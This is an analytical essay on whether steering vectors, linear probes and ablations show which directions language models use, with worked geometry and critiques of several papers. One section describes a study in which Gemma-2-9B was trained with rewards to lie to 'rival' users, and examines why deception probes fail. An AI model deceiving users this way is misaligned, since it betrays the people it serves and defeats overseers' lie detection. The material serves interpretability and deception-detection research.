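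*Curveball Steering* (2026) examined four linguistic traits, such as rudeness, and four behaviours, including power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), in a small Llama model. The best local steering direction varied across regions of activation space, and these directions formed clearer clusters for the behaviours than for the traits. Curved steering also helped more with the behaviours than with the traits. The variation in direction may be one reason a single vector works on some prompts and backfires on others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences between individual pairs of training examples point in similar directions.

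Other methods, such as angular steering, rotate the activation towards v and keep its length fixed. Adding 5 units of (1, 0) to the activation (0, 5) gives (5, 5), a turn of 45°, but adding the same vector to (0, 10) turns it by only 27°. Angular steering can turn both by 45°. It turns (0, 5) into about (3.5, 3.5), which points the same way as (5, 5) and so has the same effect on a layer that normalises its input. But whatever later layers add to the residual stream will turn the shorter vector further. The added vector's length therefore affects both how far the activation turns and how easily later layers can undo the turn.

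### What one has to specify

The effect of steering depends on the layer and the token positions as well as on the vector's direction and length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering from the middle layers onwards produced words more closely related to the concept than steering early did. They usually added the vector at every position in the prompt, while others change only the last token. Because a direction alone has no fixed effect, a complete description of an intervention with "the refusal direction" also includes the vector's length, the layer where it is added, and the token positions.

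## How many directions can produce the same behaviour?

Rotating a steering vector slightly usually doesn't change its effect. The number of directions that produce a behaviour therefore depends on how different two directions must be to count as separate, and part of that number follows from geometry alone.

### Close neighbours

Suppose that steering along v produces some behaviour. Choose d − 1 unit vectors u that are perpendicular to v and to each other, and for each one form

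0.95v + 0.312u

This vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.95 with v, so it lies 18° from v. Any two such vectors have a cosine of 0.95² = 0.9025, so they lie 25.5° apart. With d = 4,096, this construction gives 4,095 neighbours of v, each farther from the others than from v. If the vectors u only have to be nearly perpendicular, with cosines up to 0.1, there is room for about 28,000 of them by the counting argument of Garg and colleagues, and any two neighbours are still at least 24° apart.

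Steering 12 units along one of these neighbours moves the activation 11.4 units along v and 3.7 units along u. The behaviour should be about the same unless the model is unusually sensitive to u.

Ordinary sampling error produces neighbours at this distance. Braun computed difference-in-means vectors from subsets of the training examples in 36 datasets and compared each with a vector from 500 examples. In most datasets the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 examples and above 0.95 with 150. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so an error of roughly that size is to be expected with 150 examples. If the errors in two such samples are unrelated, their vectors will be about 25° apart, although both estimate the same direction.

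### Distant directions with a shared part

The same construction works for any cosine c. The vectors

cv + √(1 − c²)u

have a cosine of c with v and c² with each other. For c = 0.3, they lie 73° from v and 85° from each other, so they look almost unrelated. Yet steering 40 units along any of them moves the activation 12 units along v, exactly as far as steering 12 units along v itself. It also moves the activation 38 units along u, so this only works if the model tolerates a large push in an irrelevant direction.

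Ablation can't make up for a low cosine in this way. Suppose an activation has a component x along v and none along u. Ablating cv + √(1 − c²)u reduces the component along v by c²x, a reduction of 90% when c = 0.95 but only 9% when c = 0.3. Many more directions will therefore pass a test of sufficiency than a test of necessity, which is a good reason to run both, as Wang and colleagues do.

There is a limit to how close to perpendicular such directions can be. Suppose m unit vectors each have a cosine of at least c with v, and a cosine of at most ε with each other. Their sum S has a component of at least mc along v, and its squared length is at most m + m(m − 1)ε. A vector's component along v can't exceed its length, so m²c² ≤ m + m(m − 1)ε. If ε is smaller than c², this rearranges to

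m ≤ (1 − ε) / (c² − ε)

For c = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, at most 12 vectors fit, however large d is. Once ε reaches c² (0.09 here), this limit disappears and the number can grow exponentially with d. So a small change in the threshold for "nearly perpendicular" can raise the maximum from 12 to many thousands.

### What different methods find

Different methods of finding a vector for the same behaviour often produce vectors that point in very different directions. Nguyen and colleagues' optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to their difference-in-means vectors. Even their two versions of difference in means, "contrastive" and "synthetic", had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B but only 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B.

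Repeating a single method can also give different vectors. In one task in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a model had to learn that a meaningless codename stood for a function, such as dividing by four. The researchers trained a steering vector for the codename from five random starting points, and the five vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. They also had low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate, the average activation on the real function minus the activation on the codename. That vector worked well in early layers too.

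Part of this disagreement may come from the starting vectors, which were random and had length 1. Training did not use weight decay, which would have steadily shrunk the parts of them that the task didn't need. If training adds the same vector w to two perpendicular starting vectors of length 1, and w is perpendicular to both, the results have a cosine of |w|² / (|w|² + 1). That is only 0.2 when w is half as long as the starting vectors, even though training changed both in the same way.

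The number of layers steered also affects how similar the learned vectors are. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared vectors for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. Methods that steer at every layer learned vectors with low cosine similarity to each other, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched those of a model prompted to be sycophantic. The vectors from methods that steer at one layer were more alike. This makes sense because a method that steers at every layer can spread its effect across them in many ways, so its vector at any one layer need not be effective alone.

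In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested whether vectors pointing in very different directions act through different mechanisms, using refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors, one trained to imitate example responses and the other trained on contrasting responses as well. The cos similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

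For each vector, they then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that carries most of the steering effect. In Gemma, about 900 of 8,790 connections were enough to recover 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect. A larger circuit for one vector usually contained at least 90% of a smaller circuit for another. The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Steering with one vector still worked when only the connections in another vector's circuit could respond to it, whereas randomly chosen circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

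This is good evidence that the three vectors cause refusal through much the same circuit. It is weaker evidence that the circuit is specific to refusal, because random circuits are an easy baseline to beat. Vectors for an unrelated behaviour, added at the same layer, might act through many of the same connections. Cheng and colleagues also found that they could set 85–96% of a refusal vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and that the methods agreed on some of the coordinates that mattered. So low cosines between whole vectors may come largely from coordinates that have little influence on refusal.

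### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors

In July 2024 Jacob G-W looked for exactly perpendicular directions that had the same effect in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with d = 2,048. The search began with a vector that made the model respond in Python code. This vector came from an existing method, which looks for a vector of fixed length that changes the activations at layer 16 as much as possible when added at layer 8.

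The algorithm then used gradient descent to find another vector that caused the same change at layer 16 but was perpendicular to the first. It repeated this search, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. It generated 1,558 vectors, out of a possible 2,048, before the new ones began to shrink to zero.

About 800 of these vectors made the model write code. When asked how to build a bomb, for example, the steered model usually wrote a program that defined an object called "Bomb". With vector 893, it switched to what looked like JavaScript. The effect became unreliable soon afterwards, and from about vector 1,300 the model mostly refused the request. The count is approximate because it comes from reading outputs, mainly for this one prompt. There were also about 800 vectors in each of two other searches, one starting from a vector that made the model reply like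 an alien species and the other from a vector that made it produce science and mathematics problems.

The new vectors had lengths of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and they stopped producing code when shortened to 7.

One proposed explanation is that there is a single true direction for writing code, t, and that every vector in the set contains a little of it. A simple bound limits how much. For mutually perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_m,

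(u₁·t)² + … + (u_m·t)² ≤ 1

because the left side is the squared length of the part of t that lies in the space they span. If 800 vectors have equal cosines with t, each cosine is at most 1/√800, or 0.035. A vector of length 20 then has a component of at most 0.71 along t. The original vector, with length 7, has the same component if its own cosine with t is 0.10.

The explanation is possible, but it requires t to be almost perpendicular to every vector that anyone had used to produce the behaviour. With d = 2,048, the cosine between random directions is typically about 0.022, so a cosine of 0.035 is only 1.6 times the typical value. About one random direction in 18 would have a cosine of at least 0.035 with t. If a component of 0.71 along t were enough to make the model write code, then about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should do so.

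Averaging the code vectors gives a sharper test. The average of 20 vectors would have about the same component along t as the individual vectors, because its component is the average of theirs. But when Jacob G-W steered with the average of the first 20, the model refused the request. The average of the first three produced a harmful answer without code.

One difference is that the averages are shorter. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is about 4.5 when n is 20. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length to 20, the model produced code again. These results are hard to explain if only the component along t matters, because the unscaled averages should then have worked too.

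The rescaled averages also count against the idea that each vector has a separate route to writing code, with its own threshold. In a rescaled average of 20 vectors, each contributes a length of only about 4.5, and individual vectors fail even at length 7, so their effects must combine. All these results would fit if the effect depended on the squared length of the added vector within the space that the code vectors span. Squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up, so 20 parts of length √20 have the same total as one vector of length 20. This is only a guess, and it implies, oddly, that subtracting a code vector should work as well as adding it.

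Another possible explanation is that layers 9 to 16 may turn perpendicular vectors into similar activations. A follow-up check compared the layer-16 activations produced by different code vectors on the prompt "How do I feed the cat?" These activations were nearly parallel, while those produced by random vectors had much lower cosines. The code vectors found last produced activations that matched the others less well, and these vectors also often failed to produce code.

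The search selected vectors for their effect at layer 16, so a match there is expected. The match on an unrelated prompt is more informative. A linear function, such as the sum of two coordinates, can also send perpendicular inputs to the same output, so the match doesn't show that the layers in between must be non-linear. But if they were linear, the normalised sum of the 800 directions would have √800, or about 28, times the effect of each one per unit of length, so adding 0.71 units of it would be enough to produce the same effect. The failed averages suggest that no such direction exists for these vectors, and therefore that non-linearity matters.

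### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never single out one steering vector. Their proof concerns the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For small changes to an activation h,

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d dimensions. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v makes no difference to the logits in this approximation, because

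J(v + v₀) = Jv

The same holds for any multiple of v₀. So if the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v, and they point in different directions.

For example, in the three-dimensional toy model whose output is the sum of the first two coordinates, the Jacobian is (1, 1, 0). Adding any one of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 5) raises the output by 1, even though the last points mostly along the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the output.

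The algebra is correct, but it leaves less undetermined than the word "non-identifiable" suggests. All the equivalent vectors have the same component perpendicular to the null space. In this example that component is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is also the shortest vector that raises the output by 1. Anyone who knew J could therefore single out one vector by choosing the shortest.

A more serious problem is that J's null space may contain only zero. A matrix with fewer rows than columns must have nonzero vectors in its null space, but J has far more rows than columns, since vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and d is a few thousand. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the effective rank of J, the number of directions with more than a negligible effect, is below d. This shows only that the remaining directions are weak, and a long enough vector along a weak direction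 can still have a large effect.

The null space also depends on the prompt, because J does. Under the paper's definition, two vectors are equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt, so v₀ would have to be in the null space for all of them. If J is (1, 0) for one prompt and (0, 1) for another, each has a one-dimensional null space, but only the zero vector is in both. Similarly, at the last layer of real models, making the final activation longer barely changes the logits, because the model normalises the activation before computing them. But the direction that has almost no effect is the activation's own, which is different for each prompt.

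Null spaces also cannot explain the 800 code vectors. If v and v′ have the same linear effect, so does their average, because J(v + v′)/2 = Jv. The averages of the code vectors should therefore have produced code without rescaling, but they did not.

### Testing for equivalence

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a difference-in-means vector v at the middle layer. On 100 new prompts, they compared steering with v to steering with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Separate classifier models scored the resulting texts for each trait.

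They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as showing equivalence. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

The main weakness of this test is that adding v⊥ leaves the component along v unchanged. Even if v⊥ is as long as v, their sum is only 45° from v. The experiment therefore tests whether v keeps its effect when some noise is added. Steering with v⊥ alone would have tested whether a different direction can replace v.

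A small Cohen's d also doesn't prove that two vectors are equivalent. With 100 independent texts in each group, the standard error is about √(2/100) = 0.14, so the 95% margin of error for a single comparison is about ±0.28, which is wider than the threshold. If there were no real difference, the average absolute d would be about 0.11, close to the observed value. The results are therefore consistent with perfect equivalence, but a single comparison would often fail to detect a real difference of 0.2 or 0.3.

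In some larger tests, the effects exceeded the threshold. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average effect size was 0.24 for politeness in Llama, and 0.27 and 0.29 for sentiment in the two models. In another experiment, with prompts like those used to build the vectors, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to classifier scores varying more on these traits. But Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation, so greater variability should tend to make d smaller for a given difference.

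In another comparison, the same paper does replace v, using the first principal component of the activations, whose cosine with v was between −0.54 and 0.32. Cohen's d between the two steered outputs stayed below 0.27 for every trait. This similarity would be striking only if both vectors changed the trait, since two vectors that do nothing also have equivalent effects. The effect sizes can't establish that either vector steered the model, because they compare one steered condition with another.

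Principal components in particular may not give the best direction for steering a behaviour. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives an example in which the principal component of the differences between paired activations is almost perpendicular to the best steering direction, because the activations differ most in something other than the behaviour. Principal components of the activations themselves can miss the best direction for the same reason.

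The paper's most dramatic example is sentiment in Llama, where the cosine is −0.54 and Cohen's d is 0.19. The angle between the two vectors is 123°, though the paper describes them as nearly opposite. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the cosine could just as well have been +0.54. With the sign as reported, steering along the second vector moves activations backwards along v. If steering along v really makes text more positive, the second vector would have to offset this movement in some other way. A simpler possibility is that neither vector changed the scores much.

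### What the logits show

Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured the effects on the logits directly, with v⊥ scaled to the same length as v. If v⊥ lay in the null space, adding it to v would barely change the logits. In Qwen, adding the formality vector v moved the logits a distance of 43.7, and then adding v⊥ moved them a further 40.9. For truthfulness, also in Qwen, v⊥ moved them 118.2, compared with 113.1 for v. Over all ten combinations of model and trait, the change due to v⊥ was between 54% and 105% of the change due to v, so these random directions clearly were not in the null space.

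Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same numbers differently, as evidence that perpendicular changes disrupt the output less than random ones do. They divide the distance between the logits for v and v + v⊥ by the distance between the logits for v and a random vector of the same length. This ratio was between 0.47 and 0.73.

v⊥ is a random direction except that it is perpendicular to v, and almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to v anyway. The two cases differ because v + v⊥ keeps v and adds to it, whereas using the random vector removes v and adds something new. If the model responded equally to all directions, with no null space, the distance for the random vector would be √2 times the distance for v + v⊥, and the ratio would be 0.71. In Qwen the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

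Llama's ratios were lower because v had a larger effect than a random vector, as a steering vector should. If the effects of v and a random vector on the logits are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance the logits move when one vector replaces the other. For formality in Llama, this distance would be √(119.1² + 64.4²) = 135.4, and the measured distance was 136.6. The same calculation is within about 7% of the measured value for nine of the ten combinations and within 15% for the other. So we can explain these results without any special property of perpendicular directions.

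### How much of the space is inert?

To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which they varied appreciably. They found 57 to 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen, and concluded that most of the space is inert. (They give the inert share as 94% and 86–88%. Their formula, one minus the rank divided by d, actually gives about 98–99% and 93–94%. The published figures match one minus the rank divided by 1,000.)

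This method would find a large inert space in any model. Two hundred points can vary in at most 199 directions around their average, so the method had to count at least 95% of Llama's dimensions as inert, whatever the later layers did. More importantly, the directions in which activations vary are not necessarily the ones that affect later layers. A change that never occurs on ordinary prompts might still affect those layers strongly. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimated space matches the null space of J.

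In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to measure how much a small change in the activation grows or shrinks in different directions. The ratio of the largest growth factor to the smallest ranged from about a hundred to a million. These ratios are finite, so no layer completely eliminated any direction, and a sequence of such layers can't do so either.

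Many directions did become very weak, however. To count the strong ones, they used an effective rank based on the amounts σ₁, σ₂, … by which the Jacobian stretches a set of perpendicular directions:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

If the Jacobian stretches k directions equally and shrinks the rest to nothing, its effective rank is k. The effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 from the input of the last layer to its output, but only 6.7 from the first layer to the end of the network. Training created most of this bottleneck. In OLMo 3 7B, the same measure was about 326 before training and 42 after it.

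By this measure, a small random push early in the network mostly fades relative to a push along one of the few strong directions. This helps explain why steering vectors can work despite containing so much irrelevant material. The other 4,089 directions may still have an effect, even though the effective rank is seven. The formula squares the stretching factors, so a direction with a tenth of the effect counts for only a hundredth as much. Making the vector ten times as long would make up the difference, if the effect stayed linear. The calculation also treated each token in isolation, so it left out any influence on later tokens through attention.

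For the null-space proof, what matters is whether any direction is inert on every prompt. The matrix that answers this is the average of JᵀJ over prompts, because

v₀ᵀ(average of JᵀJ)v₀ = average of |Jv₀|²

and the right side is zero only if v₀ has no effect on any of them. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimate the effective rank of this matrix at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their best estimate is 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions, and two ways of fitting their data give 77% and 86% of d. If that is right, prompts differ so much in which directions matter that few directions are weak for all of them.

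The estimate is very uncertain, though. The exact matrix took too much compute to calculate, so Sarkar and Deka counted the sparse autoencoder features that appeared to affect the output at four autoencoder sizes, and extrapolated. One 95% interval for the rank runs from 545 to 5,130, although the rank can't exceed 2,304. When they trained autoencoders on a toy model with 50 known causal directions, the autoencoders recovered none of them. The evidence is much stronger for the low rank on single inputs than for the high rank across prompts. But for two steering vectors to be equivalent in the sense the proof requires, they must differ only in directions that are inert across prompts.

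## Why do recorded activations not show which direction the model uses?

Whether a direction matters for a behaviour depends on what later layers do with it, which activations recorded at one layer don't show. The recordings are vectors with labels such as "refused" and "answered", and many directions can separate the labelled groups equally well. The reasons for this apply to any high-dimensional data, and one of them comes from brain imaging research.

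### Any labelling is separable

Take n activations h₁, …, hₙ in a space of d dimensions, and give each a label y of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A vector w that reproduces every label has to satisfy

h₁·w = y₁, …, hₙ·w = yₙ

These are n linear equations in d unknowns. If n is no larger than d, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution. A linear probe can therefore separate the examples perfectly under any of the 2ⁿ possible labellings.

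When n is smaller than d, w is not unique, because adding any vector u that is perpendicular to all n activations leaves every score unchanged. With Jalal-Kamali's 100 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, there are at least 8,092 mutually perpendicular directions to choose u from. If w is the shortest solution and u is ten times as long, w + u has a cosine of about 0.1 with w. Two such vectors with perpendicular u's have a cosine of about 0.01 with each other, but both give the same scores as w on every recorded example.

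The difference in means has a milder form of the same problem, even though it involves no fitting. Suppose activations vary with standard deviation σ in each of k directions, and we randomly split n activations into two equal groups. Sampling error alone makes the two means differ by about 2σ√(k/n). Along the line between the means, each group still has a standard deviation of about σ, so the groups are about 2√(k/n) standard deviations apart. With k and n both 100, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 84% of the examples correctly, although the labels are random.

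On new examples, both the probe and the difference in means would fall to 50%. Testing on held-out data therefore exposes this kind of false success, if the test examples are really new. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed activations from models' step-by-step reasoning. Activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so a random split would have put examples very similar to the training examples in the test set. To avoid this, they put all the activations for each question in either the training set or the test set.

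Researchers can also repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels. This gives a fairer baseline than 50% when they have made choices during the analysis, such as reporting only the best layer. With 100 test predictions, accuracy under guessing has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best of 80 independent layers would average about 62%. Real layers resemble each other, so the actual baseline is lower, and researchers can measure it by repeating the analysis with shuffled labels.

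### Control tasks

Neither check catches a probe that memorises items that recur in the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising words and remembering their tags.

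A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the other probe's was 4.5, so the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

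The control task does not fully match the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the best model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe. Its method scored 74.48% on them, although its other tests suggested that the method itself learned little. If an activation clearly identifies each word, any labelling of words is easy to read from it, so a high score on random tags reflects the activation as well as the probe.

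A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that the activations contain the information. *How Language Models Choose Sides* treats this as the expected result, because a model that sometimes follows the system prompt and sometimes the user must represent the difference somewhere. The information may also come straight from the input. In the same paper, a classifier given no activations, only the type of constraint, the two conflicting styles and which side asked for each, predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes). A shuffled-label baseline would not reveal this, because shuffling also destroys the link between the inputs and the outcome.

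### Reading a signal and moving it

Even with unlimited data, the direction that best reads a property usually differs from the direction along which the property moves the activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurement channels:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a distractor, such as a heartbeat. The best reader is (1, −1), since x₁ − x₂ = s. It gives both channels equally large weights, but only the first contains the signal. When s changes, the data move along (1, 0). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls d a suppressor, because the reader uses the second channel only to cancel d.

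The cosine between these two directions is 0.71, but it can be much lower. If x₁ were s + 10d, the best probe would have weights (1, −10), whose cosine with (1, 0) is 0.10. A researcher who assumed that the signal is where the probe's weight is largest would then choose the second channel, which contains only d.

For two classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, and a difference in means Δ, the best linear reader under a normal distribution is

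w = Σ⁻¹Δ

In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, which makes w proportional to (1, 2). The second channel alone barely predicts the label (correlation 0.04), but the best reader gives it twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation with the label from 0.83, using the first channel alone, to 0.92.

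Multiplying both sides of the formula by Σ gives Σw = Δ, so we can recover the signal's direction from the reader w. In this example, Σ times (1, 2) is (0.42, 0), which points along the first channel, as the signal does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that replacing Σ with the covariance of all the activations together gives the same direction.

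The directions w and Δ point the same way only in special cases, such as when activations vary equally in every direction within each class. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite Haufe and colleagues' argument as their reason for building directions from average activations instead of their probes' weights.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference in means, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A very large λ gives the direction of Δ, and smaller values correct more for the covariance. The same recordings can therefore give different directions, depending on λ. In their tests, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that worked best for probing.

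The recordings can't show which of these directions later layers use. A layer that computes x₁ − x₂ and one that uses x₁ alone are both compatible with the same activations, but only x₁ − x₂ changes when the activations are shifted along (0, 1).

### One direction always erases a two-way label

If a property has two values, there is always a direction that researchers can ablate so that no linear probe can recover the property. Finding such a direction is therefore not strong evidence that the model stored the property along it.

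*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear predictors can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean. This holds for any convex loss function, such as the ones that logistic regression and least squares minimise.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output on a class is its output at the class mean. With a convex loss, spreading predictions around their average can't reduce the average loss, so the predictor does no better than if every example sat at the mean of its class. If the class means are equal, it therefore does no better than a constant guess. For the other half, suppose the means differ by Δ and start from the best constant guess. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the share of positive examples. This isn't zero, so a small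 step along Δ improves the guess.

Ablating v = Δ/|Δ| changes the difference in means from Δ to Δ − (Δ·v)v, which is zero, so a single ablation removes all the linear information in the theorem's sense. If ten unrelated features are each one unit higher on average when a model refuses, then Δ has ten equal entries, and ablating v removes all ten differences at once. A successful ablation therefore doesn't show that the ten features were one.

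Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe refitted to the same data after such an erasure has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. This result therefore confirms only that the erasure was computed correctly, and gives no information about the model.

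Removing probe directions instead gives a very different count of dimensions. In Haufe and colleagues' example, ablating the reader (1, −1) leaves both channels equal to (s + 2d)/2, from which a probe can still partly read s. Ablating (1, 0) leaves only d. Belrose and colleagues erased a part-of-speech label with 18 values in BERT, another older language model, by removing 17 dimensions. An earlier method, which repeatedly trains probes and removes the directions they use, removed 360 and still left some information that a linear classifier could read. The two counts would lead to opposite conclusions about how widely BERT spreads the information.

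For a two-way label, Belrose and colleagues' method replaces h with

h − [w·(h − m) / w·Δ] Δ

where m is the mean of all the activations and w is the best reader. It measures the property along w but changes the activation along Δ. Applied to (s + d, d), it replaces s with its average and leaves d in both channels, whereas ordinary ablation of (1, 0) would remove d from the first channel as well.

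When ablating a difference in means stops a behaviour, it may do so because it removes the average difference in many features at once. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ablation will change behaviour. For instance, it doesn't guarantee that ablating Jalal-Kamali's vector will reduce the number of clarifying questions.

Because the theorem concerns averages, information can also survive an ablation. Suppose that, after the ablation, nine out of ten refusals have a component of 1 along some direction and the tenth has −9, while all answers have 0. The means are equal, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. The theorem still holds because accuracy is not a convex loss. Later layers can also use non-linear patterns, which linear probes miss.

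He et al. study information that remains within subgroups after it has been erased overall. They erased the presence of a chest tube from numerical representations of X-rays and could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. The same could happen with refusals. For example, a coordinate could equal r − 2t, where r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 if the prompt is about medicine and 0 otherwise. If 75% of refusals and 25% of answers concern medicine, both groups average −0.5, so the coordinate gives no linear information about refusal overall. But it perfectly separates refusals from answers among medical prompts, and also among non-medical ones.

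### Properties that always occur together

If two properties coincide in every example, their labels are identical, and so is any probe or difference in means computed from those labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this problem in probes meant to detect deception. Such a probe learns to read the truth from a model's activations, and its failure when the model lies might suggest that the model has stopped representing the truth.

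Jayabahu used a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite bit. On ally trials, the secret bit and the answer the model should give are therefore the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either.

Suppose the activation has one coordinate for the true bit and another for the prescribed answer, each +1 or −1. On ally trials, the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the difference in means all separate them perfectly. On rival trials, the activations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). There, (1, 0) always classifies the true bit correctly, (0, 1) always gets it wrong, and the difference in means gives every example the same score. Testing on held-out ally trials would not distinguish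 the three directions, because the two coordinates are equal there too.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. A probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted to both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. The score of 0.006 would be expected if the first probe had learned the prescribed answer.

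One weakness of the comparison is that the second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples. Another is that the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have only detected a retained copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which copying does not easily explain. But none of the models lied reliably in that version.

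Small details of a probe's training data can affect which property it picks up. Jayabahu used 14 different wordings to tell Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, and fitted a new probe to the ally trials for each wording. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe fitted under another wording and left unchanged stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one of the wordings, the new probe and the unchanged one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. Two directions can therefore look equally good on one set of recordings and give nearly opposite readings on another.

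The remedy is to include examples that have one property without the other. Jayabahu did this by using rival trials and by changing which letter stood for which answer on every trial, so that a probe for the answer couldn't rely on the letter. But researchers can only separate properties they have thought of. Even if Arditi and colleagues' refusal data had separated "harmful" from "refused", the direction could still have represented another property, such as an apologetic tone.

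### Matching claims to evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrates each with refusal.

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer. | The model represents or computes refusal here. |
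| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks. |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have made it refuse this prompt. | The same change works on other prompts. |

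Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Probe accuracy, however high, is first-level evidence, as is the distance between two groups of activations. Steering and ablation provide second-level evidence. Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering vector as a handle for controlling a behaviour. Before anyone calls it the model's own variable, they ask for further evidence, such as that it works on other kinds of data and combines predictably with other interventions.

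One common mistake is to infer from a successful probe that the model uses the property the probe detects. Another is to infer that a concept occupies a single direction because a probe returned one. If the concept occupies several dimensions, probes trained on different datasets may return different directions, each of which captures part of it.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half had wording that could suggest more than the method established, such as "encodes" for the result of an intervention. This does not show how many of the results are wrong. The proportion also depends on which level one assigns to each verb, and Joshi and colleagues accept that many of these verbs may be conventions of the field.

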